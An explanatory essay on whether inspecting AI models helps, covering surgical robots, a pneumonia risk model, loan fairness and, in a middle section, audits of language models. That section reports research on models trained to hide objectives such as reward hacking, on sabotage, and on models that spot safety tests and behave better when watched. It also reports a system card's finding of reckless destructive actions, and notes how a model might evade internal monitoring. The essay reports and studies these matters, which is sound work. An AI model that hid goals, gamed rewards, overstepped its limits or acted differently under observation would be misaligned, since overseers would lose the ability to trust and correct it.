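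A model's structure can also help explain its failures. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a robot that moves the camera in response to spoken instructions. In ten trials of each task, the robot always succeeded at focusing, moving to an overview and stopping. It succeeded eight times out of ten each at finding an instrument's tip and at following one, and five times out of ten at levelling the horizon. The model receives only the current image, so it has no record of where the camera has just been or which areas it has already searched. A reviewer who knew this could have predicted trouble with searching and following before the first trial. Levelling the horizon was harder because the images often lacked a clear reference for "level".

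Reviewers still need trials to estimate a failure rate, and trials on living animals have only begun. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026) reported that a learned system had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. With only four trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 75% if the fourth counts as a failure. Krieger's team also planned to move on to live animals, and would then need regulatory approval for a first study in people.

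Regulators ask for documents as well as results. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator issued joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators want makers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance and known limitations and, where possible, how it reaches its output. Makers may be able to explain very little about how a network converts pixels into movements. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also provides for automatic event logs and human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment.

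Developers can make more of a robot inspectable by limiting what it learns. The care robot in *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)* uses mostly scripted motions. People can inspect the scripts, but the scripts restrict the objects and situations the robot can handle. Its designers suggest using learned movement only for small parts of a task, such as the last adjustment before a grasp, with an explicit check before the robot continues.

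### During the operation

A surgeon supervising SRT-H would have seconds to react. The high-level model produces 20 sets of instructions a minute, and if its 95% accuracy on the correction flag held in use, about one flag a minute would be wrong. The surgeon could not read every output and also watch the tissue. If the system announced only the start of each of the 17 tasks, it would be easier to follow, and the surgeon could catch errors such as starting to cut after a clip had slipped.

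The announcement is much less useful against an error in the movement itself. The low-level model generates about two seconds of motion at a time, and an instrument can reach an artery sooner than that. The injury may happen before the surgeon notices that the words contradict the picture. The surgeon's best protection is to watch the instruments and keep a hand near the stop control.

Automatic limits can act faster, and they do not depend on anyone understanding the network. In the rabbit experiment, the instruments had to pivot around the point where they entered the body. The system would abort if they strayed more than 5 mm from that point, and the error never exceeded 0.84 mm while the learned model was in control. In the fourth rabbit, a separate program stopped an arm at a joint limit before any of the model's commands had reached tissue. These limits work for hazards engineers can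 measure, such as distance or force, but they would not detect a cut through the wrong tube if the cut was precise and gentle.

A robot could also alert the surgeon when it meets something unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues consider this especially important for situations that training did not cover. They caution, however, that a robot's estimate of its own uncertainty will not capture every danger, and that frequent requests for help can overwhelm the person supervising it.

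### After an injury

After an injury, investigators again have time to inspect the robot's decisions, but they depend on what someone chose to record. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which would securely store sensor data, motor commands and control decisions. An earlier proposal, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), also includes time stamps and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI.

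With such a record from SRT-H, investigators could find where an error arose. If the instruction was to clip the left tube and the arm clipped the right one, the low-level model or the hardware was at fault. If the instruction itself was wrong, they would look at the high-level model and the images it had received. They could also see from the log whether the surgeon had overridden the robot. In the rabbit experiment, every reading above a safety threshold in the day's logs occurred while a person was steering.

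*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) made the stronger claim that a recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision. That proposal was for robots with a separate module for ethical reasoning, and the recorder would save the module's internal steps. SRT-H has no such module, and a record of the values computed inside its networks would not show exactly why it had made a wrong decision.

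Investigators could still experiment if the hospital had kept the images and the exact version of the model. They could rerun the model on the same images with a patch of glare removed and see whether the movement changed. If it did, they would have good evidence that the glare contributed to the injury, and the developer would know what to fix. They would still not know how many other patterns of light have the same effect.

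Whether a surgical recorder can help explain an injury depends on how long it keeps data and how accurately it times events. Flight recorders typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours and overwrite the rest, while some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. A patient may not report a numb hand until days after an operation, so a surgical recorder that overwrote its data on either schedule could lose the evidence. Hansen and colleagues recorded video and arm positions 30 times a second, but the devices did not share a clock, so the researchers cannot guarantee that the two records line up exactly. In a dispute over whether the arm moved before or after the tissue slipped, a small offset could make the two events appear in the wrong order.

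Investigators also need witnesses to make sense of recorded data. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a mock accident in which a volunteer wore a powered frame. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the wearer and bystanders and comparing their accounts with the robot's log. A patient under anaesthetic cannot give an account, so investigators would have to rely on the surgical team, whose own conduct may be in question. Rudzicz and Saqur (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, note that recording an operation may expose its staff to greater legal risk, and that people who know they are being recorded may behave and perform differently.

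## Does looking inside a model help predict what it will do?

Suppose two surgical robots each identify the cystic duct correctly in 97% of test images. One recognises the duct itself, while the other looks for a clamp that appears in every test image. The clamp is a shortcut, a cue that appears alongside the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. At a hospital where surgeons use no clamp, the first robot might still score 97%, while the second might do little better than guessing.

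Testing on more images from the first hospital would not distinguish the two networks, because the clamp and the duct always appear together there. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, and that testers may not discover the difference until a model fails in use. Looking inside the model might lead someone to suspect that it relies on the clamp before it fails.

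### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them hospital infections.

Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

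A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including HasAsthma(*x*) ⇒ LowerRisk(*x*), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and treated them at home would have taken away that care.

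Ordinary testing would not have caught this error. The test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients, so the asthma rule made the model's predictions about them more accurate. The distribution shift would have begun only when doctors started acting on the model.

The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk, although nobody had read it from the networks' weights. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression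 model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model of the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts it to a scale on which separate contributions add up. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs and can be read as a heat map. The finished model had 46 single inputs and 10 pairs. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression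 by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and so did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that this was also because the patients get care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, adds that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time, because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either. If that is right, the researchers' fear of further hidden errors was justified.

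Reading such a graph requires knowledge of the data. The heart-rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant either the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Repairing a graph also requires judgement. An expert can remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the data don't show how large the increase should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes edits to a similar model, in which the predicted likelihood of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The editors smoothed the curve from 81 to 87, and noted that finding the true effect of age would require further causal research.

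Whether a model needs repair also depends on its use. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who need to know how patients fare under the usual care. Doctors deciding whom to treat would need the repaired version.

The false pattern in the pneumonia case was relatively easy to recognise by inspection, because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. People inspecting the model might have missed a false pattern that sounded medically plausible. No one can say how many patients the decision protected, because the project never used the networks on real patients.

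### Searching every possible input

Someone who reads 56 graphs one at a time can still miss a dangerous combination of inputs. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose a calculation that finds the worst one. It compares the model *f* with a reference model *f*₀ that people already trust, such as a credit score with decades of use or a version of a medical device that a regulator has approved. The maximum deviation is

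max *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)), over all *x* in *C*,

where *D* measures the gap between the two outputs. *C*, the certification set, should contain every input the model could conceivably receive, however unlikely. For a medical model it might include a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

Suppose a lender's trusted reference is a decision tree with two outcomes. It predicts an 85% chance of repayment for applicants with a debt ratio of 0.4 or less, and 60% for everyone else. A new tree uses late payments and the average age of the applicant's accounts. The gaps between the two, in percentage points, are as follows:

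| New tree's prediction | Reference: 85% (debt ratio 0.4 or less) | Reference: 60% (debt ratio above 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments: 88% | 3 | 28 |
| Late payments, accounts 20 years old or less: 55% | 30 | 5 |
| Late payments, accounts over 20 years old: 95% | 10 | 35 |

The maximum deviation is 35 points, for applicants with late payments, heavy debts and very old accounts. Six subtractions cover every possible applicant, including types who never appeared in the lender's records. For larger trees, the number of comparisons is at most the number of outcomes in one tree multiplied by the number in the other.

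A model that adds up separate curves is also easy to check. If the reference gives everyone the same risk, an examiner can find the highest and lowest points of each curve, then add the highs together and the lows together, without trying every combination of inputs. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues could calculate limits on the deviation but not always its exact value. For neural networks, they had only general search methods that don't use the model's structure, and they left better methods to future research.

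A large deviation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the new model is dangerous. The model may have found a useful pattern that the reference lacks. In the example, a loan officer would want to know why very old accounts outweigh late payments. A small deviation is reassuring only if the reference is sound. If the pneumonia researchers had used their uncorrected logistic regression as the reference, the asthma error might not have shown up, because both models would have contained it.

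### Probes, features and interventions

Each layer of a large neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called activations. The network has no separate curve for asthma or for clamps, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to decode the activations.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes activations as input. To build one for the clamp, researchers would run the robot's network on images with and without a clamp, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new images, the activations carry information about the clamp, though the network may not use that information to locate the duct.

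Researchers also want to list what a network represents without deciding in advance what to look for. Single neurons are a poor guide because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and a person or a language model labels it by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models. Barez and colleagues caution that a feature can have a clear, sensible label yet play no part in the network's later calculations.

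Researchers test whether a feature matters by deleting or changing it while the network is running and seeing whether the output changes. If deleting the clamp feature makes the robot lose the duct, the robot probably relies on the clamp. This would suggest that the robot will also lose the duct in hospitals that use no clamp, which the developer could check on a few organs. If the robot still finds the duct, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may have taken over the deleted feature's role.

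Researchers can also steer a network by replacing an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. The direction *v* is usually the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, such as honest and dishonest answers, and α sets the size of the change.

### The search for a hidden objective

These tools are most valuable if they can find something that a model's answers conceal. In 2025 researchers, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the trainers did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams used different techniques, and four results are too few to show how much the internal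 tools contributed. People also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

AI agents can repeat the exercise as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test in July 2025 in which agents could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic described the interpretability tools and the training-data search as key to the agents' success. However, it had developed the agents on the same exercise, which may have inflated the results, and an outside auditor might not have access to either tool.

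Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the model's internal workings, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

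The internal tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The agent identified one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with some of the tools that generate varied prompts.

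The internal tools often found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model tended to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The comparison therefore measured the agent's skill as well as the quality of its tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have got more from the tools. However, deliberately implanted behaviours may leave clearer internal traces than behaviours that arise by themselves, which would make internal tools look better than they are.

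*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a better result with a newer internal tool. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding and did not directly require the descriptions to be true, but they became more informative as training went on. Agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to that model's training data. The two studies used different tools on different models, so they do not settle whether internal evidence is generally better than behavioural evidence.

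Some problems take little investigation to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained those three models to hide their sabotage.

### Models that recognise tests

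A clean test record predicts later behaviour only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. A model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of tests. Running more tests will only measure that 1% more precisely.

Recent models recognise some tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported its effect on Anthropic's newest public model. The model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%.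 For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

The experiment took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It needed no access to the model's activations, so behavioural tests can reveal that a model treats tests differently. But the 34% may not be the rate in ordinary use, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those attempts too.

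Internal evidence can help when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated this unspoken suspicion, and they confirmed the findings by independent methods. Researchers have also trained models to misbehave only under certain conditions. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, but probes could detect it.

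Developers now include such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. From analysis of the model's internals, Anthropic concludes that the model represented those actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This would help rule out ignorance as the cause, which observing the actions alone could not do.

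In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, one model reviewed the transcripts using interpretability tools, and a second model scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, internal readings linked Mythos's recognition that it was being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from the system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong. As cheema objects, the card hardly estimates how the choices changed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model would behave worse outside the tests, or by how much.

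Steering can help test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising tests, suppressed it, and ran the safety tests again. The internal tool improved a behavioural test but did not replace it. The result still depends on the assumption that steering changed only the model's recognition of the test, and not its willingness to misbehave.

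### From understanding to safety

Many researchers assume that understanding how a model works makes it safer. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested" and ask whether people could do the same safety work as well without interpretability. They report that prompting, which needs no internal access, often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its activations.

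Supporters of what the survey calls ambitious interpretability, such as Gao, want to reverse-engineer networks completely. They argue that a partial account cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part nobody has examined. Behavioural tests, likewise, can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A complete account would remove both problems, but current methods are far from providing one. Even for small networks that had learned a type of abstract algebra, one team published an explanation, a second found it incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both had left something out.

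Nanda and other supporters of pragmatic interpretability want tools that help with particular safety tasks, whether or not anyone fully understands the network. They test these tools on problems with known answers, such as the hidden-objective exercise, and are willing to use purely behavioural methods if those work better. Probes suit this approach because they take little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and can do so quickly enough to monitor models in use, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in the result. The weakness of this approach is that a tool nobody fully understands may stop working when conditions change. Steering directions often lose their effect on tasks slightly different from those used to find them, and nothing alerts the operator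 when this happens.

Sceptics doubt that any of these methods will reliably find deception. A model under internal monitoring might learn to spread a calculation across many components or encode it in a form the monitor misses. Barez and colleagues expect that better tools could lead to models that are harder to inspect. A probe can also raise false alarms, for example when a model reasons about deception in a novel without deceiving anyone.

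The objection is strongest against claims that a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong inside it. A suspicious feature gives testers something to check, as the asthma rule did, and they can discard it if testing reveals no problem. A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the parts of the network that were examined. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state how much they examined, and report that they found no mechanism for deception among the components they analysed, rather than that the model has none.

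## Can inspecting a loan model show whether it is fair?

Unequal lending usually shows up in the lender's records. An examiner who knows which applicants the lender approved, which group each belonged to and who later repaid can measure several kinds of unfairness without inspecting the model.

### Three measures that conflict

Demographic parity means the lender approves the same share of each group. Examiners often divide one group's approval rate by another's to get the adverse impact ratio, which is 1 at parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that such figures look more precise than they are when a group is small. If a lender approves 21 of 50 applicants from one group, the approval rate is 42%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be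 anywhere from 28% to 56%.

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the model to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Among people who would repay, it should refuse the same share of each group, and among people who would default, it should approve the same share. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone, so if the model gives applicants a 95% chance of repaying, about 95% of those in each group should repay.

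A fair lender would seem to need all three, but in general they cannot all hold when the groups default at different rates. In an invented example, 10% of group A's applicants would default and 20% of group B's. The model gives everyone either a 95% or a 45% chance of repaying, and the lender approves those with the higher score. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
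|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 855 | 665 |
| Would repay, refused | 45 | 135 |
| Would default, approved | 45 | 35 |
| Would default, refused | 55 | 165 |

The scores are calibrated because, in both groups, 95% of approved applicants repay and 45% of refused applicants would have repaid. But the lender approves 90% of group A and only 70% of group B, and it refuses 5% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid and 17% of those in group B. With these scores, it could equalise the error rates only by treating people with the same score differently depending on their group. A model that predicted every default correctly would eliminate the errors, but the lender would still approve 90% of group A and 80% of group B.

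Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, credit the general result to theoretical work by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Their own tests on credit models supported it, because different fairness measures ranked the same models differently. Someone therefore has to choose a measure before anyone can say whether a model passes.

The lender's records are also incomplete, because nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender has to estimate this, for example from how they handled loans from other companies.

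### The same gap for two reasons

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, a ratio of 0.70. (The figures in this example are invented.) The approval records show the gap but not what produces it. An analyst inspects the model and finds that it relies heavily on postcode. The lender retrains the model without postcode and tests it on the same applicants. The retrained model approves 58% of group A and 52% of group B, a ratio of 0.90, and the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 5.0% to 5.2%.

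Outcomes alone were enough to find the gap. Inspection pointed to a source, so the lender knew what to change. The second test showed that the change would lead to 20 more defaults in every 10,000 loans, a trade-off many people would think worthwhile.

A second lender's model also approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, and 5.0% of its approved borrowers default. The gap arises because the model uses existing debt, and applicants from group B owe more relative to their income. Without the debt input, the approval rates would again be 58% and 52%, but 8% of approved borrowers would default. People who object to the use of postcode may well accept the use of debt, since debt directly affects whether someone can afford another repayment. An examiner who saw only approvals and defaults could not tell the two original models apart.

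Even the use of debt in a loan model is open to dispute. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in the full study behind the 2022 paper, describe an argument that advocacy groups often make. If lenders charged minority borrowers more, the higher payments would have caused some of them to default. A model trained on those defaults would treat the results of past discrimination as evidence of risk.

A model can also approve two groups at equal rates for different reasons. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out in the totals. To detect this, Ferrara and co-authors calculate how much each input contributed to each decision, then train a second model to predict an applicant's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. The test would probably also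 flag the lender that relies on debt, because debt lowers group B's scores more often. Someone would still have to decide whether that difference is a fault.

### Why deleting a trait does not remove its influence

Neither lender gave its model data on which group an applicant belonged to, but the first model picked up some of that information from postcodes. Training gives weight to any input that helps predict default. If group B defaults more often and lives mostly in certain postcodes, those postcodes will lower an applicant's score, even if living there has no effect on anyone's ability to repay. Deleting the postcode may shift the weight to other inputs that carry some of the same information. In a model with hundreds of inputs, several together can act as a proxy for group membership even if none does alone.

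A short rule can conceal a proxy too. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of an adoption agency that approves a couple if both partners share the child's race, or if neither does but they share a race with each other. In this example, the agency may favour parents who match the child's race but must not penalise mixed-race couples. An approved couple could be told that they were accepted because they both match the child, which sounds acceptable. But two people who both match the child also match each other, so the rule approves every same-race couple and refuses every mixed-race couple.

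Cooper and Bousdira also point out a flaw in a common test, which changes only the protected trait and checks whether the decision changes. Examiners cannot run this test when the altered person could not exist. For example, if the law gives a type of parental leave only to women, there is no man on that leave to compare with a woman who took it.

Leaving out a trait can make a model less fair by one measure. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 personal loans made through an American online platform in 2019. The platform's model used neither race nor gender. The study compared the lender's returns across groups, because loans to different groups should be about equally profitable if interest rates match risk. Comparing default rates would not have shown whether the model treated groups fairly, since one group's approved borrowers may cluster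 just below the risk limit while another's are well below it.

Returns differed across groups. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women earned 9.1%. This suggests that Black borrowers and men paid less than their risk warranted and that women paid more.

The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs. The model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender to the inputs corrected both errors. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised the rate for women by 1.5. American lending law forbids using race and gender in this way. With the inputs it had, the platform apparently could not both ignore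 race and gender and charge equally risky people the same price.

Reading the platform's model would probably not have exposed this problem, because the error came from information the model lacked. Coots and colleagues could not establish what was missing, though they suggest that groups may differ in how easily they can turn to family and friends when money is short. Their profit test needs only borrowers' payments and demographic details, though they had to infer the demographic details from names and other data. But the test would not detect a lender that refused minority applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans correctly.

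### Finding the inputs behind a gap

Analysts often use post-hoc tools to find which inputs produce a gap between groups. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) traces a gender gap in one credit model to six inputs. Five of them, including savings and credit history, are standard in lending. The sixth, "telephone", had a much weaker link to repayment, so a lender would find it harder to defend.

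Blattner and Spiess tested such tools on a larger scale with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation. They trained credit models on records from a leading American credit bureau. The researchers and six technology companies then used different tools to name the ten inputs most responsible for the gap between minority applicants and others.

To check a tool's answer, the researchers rebalanced the data so that the input it named, such as bankruptcies, had the same distribution in both groups. A large improvement in the adverse impact ratio meant that the tool had found an important input. In a complex model built from many decision trees, balancing one named input raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for an input chosen at random. Balancing the top three raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random inputs.

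The better tools considered both how closely an input was associated with minority status and how heavily the model relied on it. Six of them measured reliance with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs. On average, these six beat random choice in 98% of the single-input tests, while three tools that ignored reliance beat it in only 19%. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) likewise finds that explanations focused on the inputs most related to group differences have an advantage over general-purpose ones.

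The results do not prove that the named inputs cause the gap. Balancing bankruptcies also changes related facts, such as how many applicants have missed payments. When the researchers changed only the named inputs, the gap shrank less. The best tools agreed on nearly eight of the ten inputs for simple models but on fewer than six for complex ones. Much of the disagreement came from tools picking different versions of the same information, such as two measures of a monthly balance. A lender should therefore read "bankruptcies" in such a list as a label for a cluster of financial troubles. A post-hoc explanation may also not be faithful to the model.

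### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In the postcode example, removing one input closed most of the gap with little loss of accuracy. This approach mostly failed on the credit-bureau data. Two companies recommended dropping the inputs most closely related to the gap. The complex model predicted worse without them, and its gap either did not shrink or shrank only with a large loss of accuracy. Lenders have traditionally looked for fairer models by removing inputs, which suits a short scorecard better than a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs.

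Automated searches did better. One method trains the model to maximise

predictive performance − λ × (gap between groups),

where λ sets how much weight the lender gives to closing the gap. Training the model again with different values of λ produces a range of models to choose from. A second method adds an opponent, another model that tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to defeat it. A third tries many combinations of inputs and settings without using group membership, and leaves people to compare the results.

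Before the search, a lender that used the complex models and accepted anyone with a predicted default risk below 20% would have approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. The fairest alternatives from the three methods raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and for others by 2, 0 and 8 points. But the lender would also have approved more minority applicants who went on to default, which hurts both those borrowers and the lender. The improvements largely carried over to a second set of applicants with a larger minority share.

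None of the three methods required anyone to understand why the original model was unequal, which weakens the case for inspecting a model in order to repair it. Inspection is still useful afterwards, because an automated search may keep an input that a lender would be ashamed to defend in public. Blattner and Spiess expect some lenders to keep reviewing inputs for this reason.

Simple models were not necessarily fair either. The complex models in the study generally predicted better than the simple ones and had smaller gaps. In the lending example in *Unpacking the Black Box*, restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap in approval rates by only 1.0 percentage point and made predictions considerably worse. Blattner and Spiess caution that their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders do, so the gaps were probably larger than those in commercial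 use.

### Language models in hiring and lending

Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, and researchers are studying whether lenders could use them to assess loan applications. These models can detect signs of race or gender in ordinary text.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models job applications that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept differences in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Deleting the praise of diversity from one company's description left the bias about as large.

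The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the models, the researchers examined 63 CVs for which the decision changed when only the demographic signal changed. The reasoning never cited race or gender as a factor, and a manager who read it would have seen plausible, neutral grounds for every decision.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four models whose internals were open to them. They found a direction for race much as researchers do for steering, using texts about White and Black people, then adjusted it for how much the activations normally vary and scaled it to give *u*, with a length of 1. While the model worked, they replaced each activation *v* with

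*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v*·*u* is the activation's position along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 4 and −2, for instance, the edit would move every activation to position 1, whatever the candidate's race. The researchers made a similar edit for gender.

The edit usually cut the difference in interview rates to below 1%, and always to 2.5% or less. The researchers had found the direction using a separate set of texts, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. It could therefore counter a proxy that nobody had listed in advance. The edit lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

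This is good evidence that internal access can help reduce bias. The researchers still had to compare interview rates to know the edit worked. They also studied only Black and White candidates and two genders, and their hiring tests mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

A lending experiment suggests that equal outcomes may be fragile. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White people. The models approved both groups at almost the same rate, but their activations still carried a signal linked to race. When the researchers strengthened this signal, some models reversed their decisions. Prompts that never mentioned race could also bring out a bias against applicants with Black-associated names.

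It is debatable whether the hidden signal makes the unaltered models unfair, since they treated the paired applications almost identically. The signal is better evidence of a weakness that a new prompt or further training might expose. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace it to particular features with sparse autoencoders, so an inspector who used only that tool might have missed it.

### Deciding which reasons are acceptable

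Liu and Li (2023) argue in *Is Machine Learning Unsafe and Irresponsible in Social Sciences?* that a model is not fair just because people can read it. Anyone can follow every calculation in a logistic regression, but its weights may still reflect bias in the data. An unreadable model might also pass a regulator's chosen measures of fairness.

This is a sound objection to the idea that readability guarantees fairness, and the credit-bureau study supports it. But one of Liu and Li's own examples shows that readability can help people find faults in a model. They criticise an interpretable model of reoffending in which the number of times someone had been assigned to alcohol and drug classes mattered more than earlier drug charges. They believe any experienced social scientist would consider the charges more serious. They could make this criticism because the model's developers had published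 how much each input mattered.

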